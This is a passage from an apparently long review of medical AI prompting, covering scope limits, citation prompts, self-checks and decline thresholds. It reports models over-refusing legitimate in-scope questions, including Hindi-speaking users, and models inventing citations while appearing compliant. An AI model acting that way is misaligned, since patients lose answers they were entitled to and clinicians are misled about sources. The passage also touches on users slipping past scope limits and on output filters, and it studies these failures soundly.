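| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 → 56.6 | 37.3 → 93.8 | 79.9 → 71.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7 → 37.1 | 18.2 → 69.3 | 63.9 → 51.2 |

The main result is that the reminder raised Llama-3.3's combined score by 41 points; this figure is not a change in the refusal rate. Simplifying the question gained Llama-3.3 23 points. The reminder also makes the model state a yes or no before it answers, which may explain part of the improvement.

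The reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma-3 worse, because they began to decline questions they should have answered. Mistral gained 8 points in English, but in Hindi its acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 67% to 19%. A clinic that tested such a reminder only in English could deploy a model that declines most in-scope questions from its Hindi-speaking patients.

The combined score weights disguised and plain questions equally, which exaggerates the importance of disguised questions for most clinics. Qwen-3 235B scores 78 but would be close to perfect if users asked only plain questions. However, a prompt is not a security barrier, and a determined user may get past the scope limit even with the best-scoring models.

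Fine-tuning was not an easy substitute for prompting. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3 4B on about 2,000 examples of in-scope and out-of-scope questions, and its score fell from 51 to 9.

### Sorting questions about heart failure

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, Zhang, Phan and colleagues use a separate step to judge whether a question is in scope. They were designing an after-hours chatbot for heart-failure patients in Canada, who can message nurses through an app only during working hours.

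GPT-3.5-Turbo generated 109 questions from a patient-education website. The researchers reviewed them and classed 66 as answerable, 17 as "helpful deferral" and 26 as non-answerable. Answerable questions get quotations from the website. Deferral questions, which concern lifestyle and self-care, get a recommendation to consult a professional, followed by quotations from the website. Non-answerable questions get a fixed apology that refers the user to a professional.

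GPT-3.5-Turbo then sorted the questions, using a prompt with five examples per category and an instruction to be cautious.

| Correct category | Sorted as answerable | Sorted as deferral | Sorted as non-answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable (66) | 43 | 15 | 8 |
| Deferral (17) | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Non-answerable (26) | 0 | 0 | 26 |

The model answered none of the 26 non-answerable questions, although with so few questions the true rate of answering them could still be as high as about 11%. It also gave the fixed apology to 12 of the other 83 questions (14%), including what to do about dizziness while taking ACE inhibitors or ARBs, two common groups of heart drugs, and whether to take these drugs with food. The model sorted another 15 answerable questions as deferrals, which matters much less because those users still get the information after a warning.

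At these rates, the sorter would bring the error rate in the invented example to 5%, the same as a perfect limit would, but it would also turn away about 116 people with in-scope questions.

The non-answerable category is too broad. It covers questions that the website doesn't address, requests for a diagnosis and situations that need immediate care, and all of them get the same apology. That apology invites the user to try another question, which is a poor response to a medical emergency.

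The same model also wrote and sorted the questions, which probably made them tidier than real ones. Zhang, Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their system has trouble with abbreviations such as "HF" and with lay terms, and no patient has yet tested it.

### When a conversation drifts

A model that stays within its permitted scope on the first question may stray from it later in the conversation. The system prompt stays the same while the user's messages and the model's replies accumulate after it, and an out-of-scope reply becomes part of the text that shapes the next one.

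Lei and colleagues tested this on an assistant for staff questions about pay and leave, which was initially much stricter than average. After Llama-3.3 had answered one disguised question, its refusal rate fell from nearly 100% to 53% for plain out-of-scope questions and from 69% to 3% for disguised ones. Gemma-3 still refused almost all the plain ones, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 74% to 23%.

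In *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health*, Waaler, Hussain and colleagues built a GPT-4 chatbot that explains a manual on living with schizophrenia to patients and carers. To keep the chatbot from drifting from its sources or its role, three separately prompted models check each reply before it goes out. One compares the reply with the passage it cites, another looks for claims without a source, and the third checks the tone and whether the chatbot has slipped into a role such as therapist.

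This critical analysis filter checks the reply with the cheaper GPT-3.5 first and uses GPT-4 only if something looks wrong. GPT-4 can then accept the reply, attach a warning or reject it. The chatbot receives the warning as feedback for its next turns, and another model rewrites a rejected reply.

To test the filter, the researchers first talked to the chatbot without it until the chatbot began to drift towards the role of an expert on diet, social interaction or social activism. An AI playing the user then asked four more questions designed to pull the chatbot further into that role. They ran this three times for each role, with and without the filter, and three people scored every reply from 0 to 4.

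With the filter, 29 of 36 replies (81%) were acceptable, compared with 3 of 36 (8%) without it. The abstract misprints the 29 as 7. These counts fit a threshold of 3 points for an acceptable reply, although the paper gives the threshold as 2. At 2 points, 30 replies would be acceptable with the filter and 8 without it, which is still a large difference.

The chatbot still drifted with the filter. In five of the nine conversations, at least one reply scored zero. It recovered in three of them, and in the other two the zero came on the last reply, so the chatbot had no chance to recover. Without the filter, every conversation ended with low scores.

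A reply with an acceptable score may still be medically wrong. A reply earns full marks if the cited passage supports it, or if the chatbot states that its advice has no source and tells the user to verify it. Bad dietary advice with both disclaimers would score 4. The result is good evidence that the filter keeps the chatbot within its instructions, but only indirect evidence about factual errors.

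Waaler and colleagues also checked whether the filter would interfere with ordinary use. On ten typical questions about schizophrenia, it flagged two replies, and most raters agreed with the criticism both times. Ten questions are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, but they are enough to show that the filter does not flag every reply.

### What a refusal costs

Some refusals come from a model's training rather than the developer's prompt. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured these refusals in *Health-ORSC-Bench* by sending health questions to 30 models without a system prompt. They had a model rewrite harmful requests on subjects such as self-harm, drug abuse and medical misinformation as harmless questions that still sounded risky. They kept the 31,920 questions that at least four of seven moderation models judged harmless.

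Of the hardest questions, about 1,000 in all, GPT-OSS-120B refused 81%, GPT-5 67% and Claude Opus 4.1 50%. MedGemma-4B, which has medical training, refused 48%, and Qwen-Max refused almost none.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary patients, because the researchers chose the hard questions on the basis that at least ten of the 30 models had refused them. Some of the questions also do not look entirely harmless. One is a request for help "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story", which sounds like misrepresenting images of a mole. Fifteen models refused it, which seems reasonable.

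A low refusal rate isn't good in itself either. Qwen-Max was also less likely than the GPT models to reject requests that really were harmful. Meditron-7B refused only 7% of the hard questions, but it gave useful, safe answers to fewer than 10% of them.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues argue that patients who meet repeated refusals may turn to less reliable sources. They didn't measure this, but it is plausible. A heart-failure patient who asks why her tablets make her dizzy, and is refused an answer, still has to decide whether to take the next one. She may ask on a forum or stop taking the drug.

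The wording of a refusal affects the product's safety. A bare apology does more harm than a reply that says what the assistant can't help with, names someone who can, and gives an emergency number where one might be needed. Developers should also test their in-scope questions on the model without added instructions before writing any limits. If the model already refuses to discuss overdose thresholds, a prompt that lists doses as a permitted subject may not change that.

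## Restricting answers to supplied evidence

A scope limit does not change the error rate on in-scope questions. To lower that rate, developers often supply documents with each question and tell the model to rely only on them, as in the example prompt's evidence restriction.

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose a patient asks the medicines assistant for the highest daily dose of ibuprofen for an adult. The software retrieves passages from its leaflets, and the model has to answer using only these passages and cite the one that supports each claim. In some products, a separate program then compares the answer with the passages and rejects any claim they don't support.

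The search may return the wrong passage, such as the dosing table for a children's syrup. It may also find the right leaflet but miss the answer, because search software usually cuts documents into short pieces and may not return the one with the dose. The model should then decline to answer, but it may instead give one of the many ibuprofen doses in its training text.

Having the right passage doesn't guarantee the right answer either. If the leaflet allows 400 mg three times a day, a model that misreads it may give 400 mg as the daily limit. Or it may give the correct limit of 1,200 mg but cite the leaflet's storage instructions. That answer would do no harm here, but a reader who doesn't check the citation can't tell it from a supported one.

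The instruction to use nothing but the supplied text targets only the dose that comes from memory. It can't repair a bad search, and a model that misreads a passage may still be keeping to the supplied text. The separate check can also miss errors, because it will accept an answer that faithfully repeats the children's dose from its passage.

Many checks rely on another language model, which can also misread text. CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare* describes VeriFact, which compares statements in a generated clinical document with the patient's electronic record. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes SourceCheckup, which splits an answer into single statements and checks each against the sources the model gave. In a test with 1,200 medical questions, four of five models produced many invalid web addresses. A model that searched the web first didn't have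 this problem, although a working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

### Six models and a duty to cite

Pawlik and Deniziak (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems*, tested the effect of prompts that demand citations. They gave 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set drawn from US medical licensing exams, to six open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters: Command R, Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo, Qwen 2.5 and two sizes of Gemma 2.

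The evidence came from 18 medical textbooks, cut into overlapping pieces of 250 tokens. For each question, the software picked the 15 pieces closest in meaning, reranked them with a second model and put the best five in the prompt. Five pieces are about one ten-thousandth of the textbooks, so the answers depended heavily on the search finding the right ones.

Each model answered under four conditions.

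| Condition | Textbook passages | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | An answer from the model's own knowledge |
| Neutral | Yes | An answer that takes the passages into account |
| StrictCitations | Yes | A passage identifier for every claim |
| Expert-CoT | Yes | Staged clinical reasoning, ending with a final check |

The neutral and strict prompts generally raised accuracy over the baseline, by as much as 41.2 percentage points for Gemma 2 27B. That is surprisingly large, since Pawlik and Deniziak cite earlier work in which retrieval typically added 10% to 15%. Their scoring program searches for the word "Answer" followed by a letter, so a correct answer written another way would be scored as wrong. Some of the gain may therefore come from models following this format more often. For Llama 3.1, the change from the baseline to strict citations was not statistically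 significant (p = 0.093).

Neither result isolates the effect of the citation requirement, because both comparisons start from a prompt with no documents. The neutral and strict conditions use the same passages, so the difference between them comes from the instructions. The difference between baseline and neutral comes mostly from the passages. A developer who already has retrieval and is considering a citation rule can ignore the 41 points and look at the difference between neutral and strict.

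Expert-CoT lowered accuracy in all six models, even though they had textbook passages to work from.

To measure support, Pawlik and Deniziak compared every sentence of an answer with every retrieved passage. The comparison gives a similarity score, the cosine, which is 1 for texts with the same mix of letter sequences and 0 for texts that share none. They counted a sentence as unsupported if its best score was below 0.22:

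$$\text{unsupported ratio} = \frac{\text{sentences whose best similarity to any passage is below } 0.22}{\text{all sentences}}$$

With the strict citation prompt, which required a source for every claim, the ratio was still 87% to 88% for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Taken literally, this means nearly nine in ten sentences lacked support. With Expert-CoT, the ratio was about 95% or more.

The ratio measures shared spelling, so readers shouldn't take it literally. A correct paraphrase of a textbook can fall below the threshold, while "do not give amoxicillin" is spelled almost the same as "give amoxicillin" but means the opposite. Pawlik and Deniziak say that a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean clinical errors, but a low ratio wouldn't show that an answer is safe either. Their statement that strict citations "effectively" suppress unsupported content is also hard to reconcile with the 87% figure.

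Their account of how the models failed is more useful. Command R mostly kept to the passages but drew wrong conclusions from them when they were incomplete. Under the strict prompt, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 often gave medically correct answers from their weights, either ignoring the lack of support or inventing a citation. Such answers would earn full marks on an exam, but in a clinic an invented citation sends a pharmacist to a passage that doesn't exist, and the pharmacist has no warning when a remembered fact is out of date.

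Pawlik and Deniziak also suggest flagging unusually long answers, because longer answers tended to have less support (a correlation of 0.81). They calculated the correlation from averages for each model and condition, so it is weak evidence about any single answer. For Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1, wrong answers under Expert-CoT were just over 6% longer than right ones, which is a small difference on which to base a warning to a clinician.

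The study recommends that clinical assistants decline to answer when the evidence is missing, but none of its four measures counts refusals. So it can't show how many questions the model would decline under a strict citation rule, or whether those would be the right ones to decline.

### Letters written from complete records

If the search is perfect, any remaining factual errors come from how the model handles the facts. Awan and Raza (2026) came close to testing this in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*. Prior authorization is the approval a US insurer requires before it will pay for certain treatments, and doctors request it by letter.

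Awan and Raza wrote 45 fictional cases in five specialties. Each prompt supplied the diagnosis and its code, the requested drug and dose, and every earlier treatment with its result. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote one letter per case, 135 in all. The models' average scores ranged from 11.69 to 11.98 on a 12-point scale for content and structure.

The researchers looked for invented drugs, trials, clinical values and insurer rules, and for wrong diagnosis codes. They confirmed none in the 135 letters. But they checked only five letters by hand, line by line against the case, and finding no errors in five letters would be unsurprising even if one letter in five contained an error.

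The prompt gave the model a role ("a medical prior authorization specialist") but, as Awan and Raza describe it, did not tell the model to use only the supplied facts. Their result therefore supports giving a model complete information, but it doesn't show what effect restricting the model to that information would have.

The letters also show how the models handled missing information. The prompts, as described, did not contain the procedure billing codes that many insurers need. GPT-4o left these codes out of all 45 of its letters. Claude included some in 22 letters and Gemini in 23, presumably drawing on the models' weights. Those codes may be correct, but Awan and Raza did not include billing codes among the five kinds of fabrication they looked for. Also, 68 of the letters cited clinical trials, but only the hand-checked letters had every citation compared with the case.

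Awan and Raza expect more errors when records are incomplete and the model has to fill gaps from training. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) left more for the model to find, telling ChatGPT-5 to choose the diagnosis code itself and supply at least one reference with a web address. It wrote 29 letters for kidney patients. Two reviewers read every letter, and a third settled disagreements.

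Six letters (21%) had wrong or inconsistent codes. One letter cited a trial of an anaemia drug to support a phosphate-lowering drug, which the reviewers counted as a false statement. They faulted the references in two others, one for relying on data for a different drug and one for a dead link. A letter for eculizumab argued well for the drug but omitted the meningococcal vaccination that its label calls for.

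The comparison between the two studies is suggestive at best. They used different models and different specialties, and Aiumtrakul and colleagues checked far more thoroughly. Some of the errors also didn't come from missing facts. Several letters gave chronic kidney disease as stage 3b although the model had the patient's filtration rate, around 46 to 50, which belongs to stage 3a. A fairer test would take one set of records, delete selected fields and see whether the output contains a gap, a request for the information or invented details.

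Language models are particularly weak at providing references. *Large Language Models to Help Appeal Denied Radiotherapy Services (2024)* reports that every model tested, including GPT-4web, was poor at supporting clinical claims with real, relevant papers.

### A filter for untraceable numbers

Ordinary software can easily check some facts, especially numbers. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes MedROAD V3, a hospital system that estimates whether a cardiac intensive-care patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. When the risk passes a threshold, Claude writes a three-sentence alert for the patient's chart.

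The prompt supplies the risk score, the threshold and the five features that weighed most in the score. It also tells the model not to speculate beyond the data. Free text from the patient's record never enters the prompt. A filter then extracts the numbers from the alert and looks for each among the supplied values, with some allowance for rounding:

$$\text{grounding score} = \frac{\text{numbers that match a supplied value}}{\text{all numbers in the alert}}$$

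If the score is below 0.90, the system discards the text and fills in a fixed template instead. A single untraceable number is enough to reject any alert with fewer than ten numbers. An alert with ten could still pass with one untraceable number, but these alerts are short.

Boulanger ran the filter, along with a check on the alert's form and wording, on 180 alerts written from the records of past patients. The two checks rejected seven alerts, all by mistake. Four contained the phrase "white blood cell count", and the wording check treated "white" as a reference to race. The other three mentioned the 12-hour horizon, which the developers had forgotten to put on the list of permitted numbers. An earlier version of the filter had read the digits in a patient's case reference as clinical values.

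The filter has not yet caught an invented number in real output. The model may have invented none, which would fit the clean letters, since here too the prompt contained every number it needed. But no clinician reviewed the 180 alerts, and Boulanger reports no hallucination rate. He describes the checks as inert on these patients and says their false rejection rate needs to be measured before anyone presents them as a safety mechanism.

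Even a flawless number filter would miss a drug named without a dose, or bad advice based on correct values. It also can't catch errors in the information the software supplies, and in MedROAD V3 some of that information was wrong. A formatting fault labelled every change in a measurement as "rising", so the prompt described a falling troponin (a marker of heart damage) as rising. An alert that repeated this error would have complied with the prompt and passed the filter. The same prompt wrongly listed time since admission under "physiological drivers" whenever it ranked among the top five. Boulanger has corrected both faults but hasn't rerun the test.

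The fixed template can also mislead. In one example, it listed a feature that lowered the patient's risk as a main reason for the alert. Removing the language model eliminates its fabrications, but someone still has to check the software that selects and labels the facts.

### What web verification costs

The number filter covers values from the patient's chart but cannot check claims about guidelines. A system can check those by searching the web before it shows the answer. In MedROAD V2, an earlier system, the model suggested diagnoses and cited the literature. Boulanger reports that its overall hallucination rate fell from about 10% to about 3% after the developers made web verification mandatory for clinical content.

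The improvement varied by type of error. Fabricated citations fell by 85% to 95%, and outdated information and wrong guideline details by 60% to 70%. Drug dosing errors, probably the most dangerous of these, fell least, by 50% to 60%.

These second-hand figures are difficult to judge without knowing how many answers they are based on. Boulanger mentions that two physicians reviewed 50 cases from V2. If the rates come from those cases, errors fell from about five cases to one or two, which could easily be luck. The comparison also combines the effects of the search and the extra checking, so it can't show how much either contributed, let alone how much the wording of the instruction mattered.

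Verification made V2 three to five times slower. Boulanger puts the wait for Claude's text in V3 at 1.8 seconds, so a similar slowdown there would mean roughly 5 to 9 seconds. That delay would be acceptable for an intensive-care alert that the system recalculates every five minutes. It would be more annoying for a doctor who asks several questions in a row during a consultation, and the doctor might turn the feature off.

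V3 has no web verification, and Boulanger warns against assuming that the 3% rate applies to it. For recommended actions and any guideline claims they imply, he puts V3's rate closer to the old 10%.

### Ontologies in the prompt and in the decoder

Developers can also draw evidence from a medical ontology, a structured list of concepts and the relationships between them. It might record that amoxicillin is a penicillin, a penicillin is an antibiotic, and an electrocardiogram is a test of the heart. In ontology-guided prompting, software looks up the relevant terms and relationships and adds them to the prompt.

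Mehenni's master's thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries* (2025), uses this technique to summarise hospital notes. The software first identifies the concepts that matter to a given specialty. For each concept, such as the electrocardiogram, it prompts the model to extract what the notes contain, then assembles the results into a structured record. The model writes the summary from this record.

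Mehenni also constrains the decoding, the step in which a program picks each token. An ontology in the prompt changes the probabilities it picks from, while constrained decoding changes how it picks. In Mehenni's version, the program develops several candidate continuations side by side, a method called beam search, and gives each one extra points on three grounds:

- it mentions concepts that belong under the one in question, such as a particular drug under "Drug or medicament";
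- it fits the properties that the ontology records for the concept;
- its wording overlaps with the patient's notes.

Candidates with more points are more likely to be kept, but an unsupported phrase can still get through if the model gives it a high enough probability. A strict decoder would give forbidden tokens a probability of zero, which no prompt can guarantee. Either kind of decoding requires control over the generation program. Developers have that control when they run an open model, but usually get only limited options when they rent a commercial model over the internet.

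Mehenni reports fewer hallucinations than with ordinary decoding on MIMIC-III, a collection of real hospital records. The evaluation used another language model, Prometheus-2, as the judge, so clinicians still need to confirm the result.

An ontology works well against invented entities but poorly against false claims about a patient. "Penmerol" appears in no drug list, so a strict constraint would block it. Appendectomy is a valid concept, but an ontology doesn't record whether a particular patient had one. Mehenni's scoring helps catch such errors by giving points for overlap with the notes, though a note that reads "no history of appendectomy" would also earn points for a false claim that the patient had one.

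### Can the reductions be combined?

Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies, published between January 2019 and April 2025, of ways to reduce such errors. One table lists a percentage reduction in hallucinations for each method, but the text often describes the same numbers differently.

| Method | "Reduction" in the table | Description elsewhere in the review |
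|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 30–50% | Fewer factual errors than without retrieval |
| Knowledge graphs (networks of medical facts) | 25–45% | Lower hallucination rates |
| Self-reflection by the model | 20–35% | Better factual accuracy |
| Specialised training | 15–25% | Fewer hallucinations than with standard training |
| Human review | 85–95% | Overall accuracy |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke errors) | 20–40% | Better detection of hallucinations |

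The difference between a 90% reduction in errors and 90% accuracy matters most for human review. If a system starts with errors in 20% of its answers, a 90% reduction leaves errors in 2%, while 90% accuracy leaves them in 10%. Red teaming finds errors, but fewer will reach patients only if someone then fixes the cause.

Basu and Huynh did not pool the studies in a meta-analysis, because the designs, outcomes and measures differed too much. They were right not to, since pooling requires studies that measure roughly the same thing, and these studies define hallucination differently and use different denominators. The denominator alone can change a result considerably. In the first section's invented example, the 60% fall in errors shrinks to 49% when only answered questions are counted.

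Most of the studies also gave qualitative assessments without standard numbers, and Basu and Huynh rated only 11 of the 44 as high quality. Seven of the studies were themselves systematic reviews, so a single experiment may count more than once. The ranges are best read as results that some researchers have reported. They don't justify ranking the methods, or multiplying the ranges together to predict the effect of combining two methods.

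The 30% to 50% figure for retrieval compares models that have documents with models that have none, so it doesn't show the effect of restricting answers to those documents, although it is the figure developers are most likely to borrow for that purpose. To find out what "use only these passages" would add, a hospital that already retrieves its own guidelines would need to run the same questions with the same passages twice, once with that instruction and once without it, and count refusals as well as errors.

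## Asking the model to reason, check itself or decline

Many medical prompts also include general instructions, such as to think step by step, check the answer before giving it, or admit not knowing. If a developer adds all of these and a clinical role at once, and errors fall, nobody can tell which change reduced them. The most informative studies keep the medical wording fixed and change one instruction at a time.

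### Writing out the steps

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write its intermediate steps before its answer, so that each step can guide what follows. If a drug's dose is 5 mg per kilogram a day, split into two, and the patient weighs 80 kg, a model that answers immediately has to produce "200 mg" in one step. A model that first writes "5 × 80 = 400 mg a day" only has to halve that number. The steps add no facts, though. If the model learned 50 mg per kilogram instead of 5, it will calculate a tenfold overdose even if its arithmetic is correct.

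In the November 2025 revision of their paper, Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven tasks and found fewer hallucinations with chain-of-thought prompting in 86.4% of comparisons. That figure doesn't measure how large the reductions were. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models, chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy from 87.6% to over 97%, eliminating more than three quarters of the errors.

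An earlier version of the paper describes the method, which used questions from Med-HALT, a benchmark for medical hallucinations. Three of the benchmark's tasks test reasoning, for instance by offering only wrong options, and four test memory, for instance by asking for a paper's title from its number in the PubMed database. The chain-of-thought condition added only the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the question, so medical wording can't explain the gain.

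A separate condition added a system prompt telling the model to act as a medical expert and avoid making assumptions. This also noticeably reduced hallucinations, particularly in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Kim and colleagues did not test the expert role and the warning against assumptions separately, but they cite research suggesting that personas may not help on objective tasks. Since expert roles did little to improve exam scores, the warning seems the more likely cause.

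Physicians who reviewed the remaining errors attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about cause or time rather than missing knowledge. For example, a model might blame a rash on an antibiotic that the patient started two days after the rash appeared. An evidence restriction wouldn't prevent this mistake, because both dates are in the record. The share probably depends on the tasks. In the earlier version, physicians reviewed how models ordered the events of published cases, interpreted laboratory results and suggested diagnoses. Ordering events is entirely about time, so an assistant that answers questions about side effects would probably make fewer errors of this kind.

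### When the steps do harm

Other studies found the opposite effect. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) reports that chain-of-thought prompting systematically lowered accuracy on clinical text, most of all in weaker models. Failures tended to occur when the reasoning was longer and less closely tied to the clinical concepts in the text. Clinical abbreviations and numbers were among the features associated with wrong answers. In Pawlik and Deniziak's citation study, a prompt for staged clinical reasoning also lowered accuracy in all six models.

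The kind of task may explain part of the disagreement. Working through the alternatives helps a model answer a self-contained question with a misleading option. A model extracting a potassium level from a discharge note mostly has to find the number and copy it, and each extra sentence of reasoning is a chance to misread something and build on the mistake. No study has tested this explanation directly, and differences between the models may matter as much. A developer building a tool that extracts medication lists still has little reason to add the instruction without testing it.

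The gain is also harder to interpret for models that reason without being told. Developers now train most leading models to write out steps before they answer, so the extra sentence may be redundant. The earlier version of the paper by Kim and colleagues found that recent models started with fewer hallucinations and gained only moderately from the sentence. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons by default, gained almost 10 points. Perhaps the sentence made it reason longer over questions that looked easy, or made its answers easier for the scoring program to read. A team using a current model shouldn't expect to repeat the 86.4%, but it can easily measure the sentence's effect by running its own questions with and without it.

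### General models and medical models

In tests by Kim and colleagues, general-purpose models typically gave hallucination-free answers 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for medically trained models. Taken at face value, this suggests that medical training makes models perform worse on medical tasks.

A simpler explanation is that the general models were better to begin with. The medical models in the earlier version included PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca, which were built on early Llama models and hallucinated about 60% of the time. The general models included OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.0. To isolate the effect of medical training, a study would have to compare the same model before and after that training.

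Dennstädt's *Medicine*, an article for the German news site heise, reports a similar result for commercial products. In a *Nature Medicine* study by a team at NYU Langone Health, general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The study is contested. Spichak, a correspondent for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, points out that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of system improves patient outcomes.

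A strong general model is a reasonable starting point for someone writing a domain constraint, because instructions to reason or self-check only work on a model that can follow them. Some medically trained models can't.

### Asking for a second look

In self-reflection, the model reviews its own answer and revises it. This can work if spotting a mistake is easier than avoiding it. But the same weights produce both the answer and the review, so a model that has learned the wrong dose will probably fail to correct it.

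Ji, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection*, developed an early version for medical questions, with three nested loops:

1. The model writes background knowledge about the question. A scorer rates how factual it is, and the model rewrites it until the score is high enough.
2. The model answers from this background. A scorer checks that the answer agrees with the background, and the model revises it if not.
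3. A final check asks whether the answer addresses the question. If it doesn't, the process starts again from the beginning.

The scorer in the first loop needs no reference text. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a language model gives to each token of the background text:

$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(k_t \mid k_1,\dots,k_{t-1};\ \text{instructions, examples, question})$$

Here $k_t$ is the $t$-th of $m$ tokens. A high score means that the text is easy for a language model to predict from those instructions. This is a weak guarantee of accuracy, because a popular medical myth is also easy to predict.

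Ji and colleagues scored the answers with a classifier that gave 1 to an answer that follows from the reference text, 0 to a neutral one and −1 to a contradiction. The average score rose for all four models tested with the loops, on all five sets of questions. ChatGPT went from 0.64 to 0.85 on one set but only from 0.80 to 0.83 on another. Alpaca-LoRA, a small model, rose from 0.09 to 0.46 on the set where it started lowest. These models made many mistakes that a second attempt could fix, such as replying to a question about heart surgery with advice on vitamin C and smoking.

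Stronger models have less to gain from reflection. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on three sets of exam and research questions. The first prompt already described the model as a board-certified physician and asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison shows what reflection adds to those instructions. On MedQA, accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.8% for GPT-4o and from 74.8% to 76.0% for GPT-4o mini. On PubMedQA, it fell by about two points for both models. On HeadQA, it fell by just under a point for GPT-4o and didn't change for GPT-4o mini.

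These are net figures. A gain of one percentage point might mean that the model corrected three answers in a hundred and spoiled two. The spoiled answers matter in a clinic because a wrong "correction" leaves the doctor worse off than if the model had stopped at its first, correct answer.

### Learning from earlier mistakes

In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) give the reviewing model examples from a collection of past answers. To build the collection, they had BioMistral-7B, a medically trained model, answer 962 questions about real hospital discharge summaries. GPT-4o judged 348 of the answers wrong. BioMistral got 74% right when the question came with one summary, but only 39% when it came with three.

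In the main test, a model answers a question and then looks for the most serious error in its answer. If it finds none, the answer stands. If it finds one, software retrieves an example based on the most similar discharge summary, and the model writes a new answer with the example and its own criticism in the prompt. It then compares the two answers and keeps the original if the revision contains more errors. (The paper describes the example as a past error with its correction in one place, and as a correct answer in another.)

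Every condition gave the model the role of a medical expert answering questions about discharge summaries, so the role can't explain the differences between conditions. The accuracy figures below correct for the automated judge's mistakes.

| Model | Direct answer | With self-critique | Change in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 76.9% | 85.9% | +9.0 | <0.001 |
| BioMistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | +2.3 | 0.11 |
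| Llama-3.1 8B | 92.1% | 94.1% | +2.0 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.3% | 98.0% | +1.7 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6% | 92.8% | +1.2 | 0.02 |

Retrieved examples without the self-critique gave little or no improvement, even when they showed a past error next to its correction. Two chain-of-thought prompts helped only some models. The self-critique therefore looks like the useful part. But the prompt for the new answer, unlike the one for the direct answer, also asked for two or three sentences "based strictly on the discharge summary". Some of the gain may come from the length limit and the restriction to the summary, which a developer can add without the extra steps.

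The size of the gains also depends on the correction for the judge's mistakes. From 100 answers that medical students had checked, Liao and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o accepts 95.4% of right answers and 15.4% of wrong ones. They then computed

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{\text{judged accuracy} - 0.154}{0.954 - 0.154}$$

Dividing by 0.80 enlarges every difference by a quarter, so DeepSeek's gain was about 7 points before the division and 9 after it. The 15.4% comes from only 13 wrong answers, two of which GPT-4o accepted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 45%. According to the text, the judge had rejected 37 of the 100 answers, but the published counts imply 15.

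BioMistral gained little because it could hardly perform the task. Its context window holds about 4,000 tokens, and long notes left almost no room for instructions. When Liao and colleagues asked it to find its own mistakes, it often produced unrelated biomedical text.

A check is more likely to work if it uses information that the first answer lacked. Kim and colleagues describe Chain-of-Knowledge, a method in which the model writes its reasoning, selects the relevant fields of knowledge and then corrects each step against material retrieved from them. It was on average 4.9% more accurate than plain chain-of-thought prompting across medical, physics and biology questions. For a medicines assistant, checking the draft answer against the leaflet serves the same purpose.

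### How sure is sure enough?

The instruction to decline applies when neither reasoning nor checking gives the model a good enough chance of being right. The chance required depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

Under the scoring in the first section (1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal, $-k$ for a wrong answer), a model that answers with a probability $p$ of being right earns on average

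$$p - (1-p)\,k$$

This is more than zero when $p$ is above $k/(1+k)$. To place the cut-off at a chosen threshold $t$, set $k/(1+k) = t$ and solve for the cost:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

With that penalty, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $t$. For $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so one wrong dose cancels out nine right ones. A model with a 95% chance of being right gains half a point on average by answering (0.95 − 0.05 × 9). At 90% it breaks even, and at 80% it loses a full point.

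If a refusal also loses $d$ points, answering is better whenever $p$ exceeds $(k-d)/(1+k)$. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a refusal loses 1, the threshold drops from 90% to 80%. A tool for patients may therefore need a lower threshold than a tool for pharmacists.

A developer could write the threshold into the prompt: "Answer only if you are more than 90% sure. A wrong answer loses nine points." This is more specific than "be careful", but calibration limits how well any wording can work, because the model needs a usable estimate of its own reliability. If it acts as though it were 95% sure of answers that are right 80% of the time, it will answer when it should decline and lose an average of one point per answer.

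### Ten thousand questions with permission to decline

Kim and Lim, in *Hallucination Mitigation in LLMs via Prompt Constraints*, tested permission to decline outside medicine, using 10,000 questions from SQuAD, a general reading test that supplies a passage with each question. The plain prompt contained only the passage and the question. The strict prompt also forbade guesses beyond the passage and allowed the model to say it didn't know.

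The table's first three columns of figures come from Kim and Lim. The last two are calculated from those three, and the score uses the 9-point penalty for a wrong answer.

| Model and prompt | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | "Don't know" (%) | Errors among answers | Score per 100 questions |
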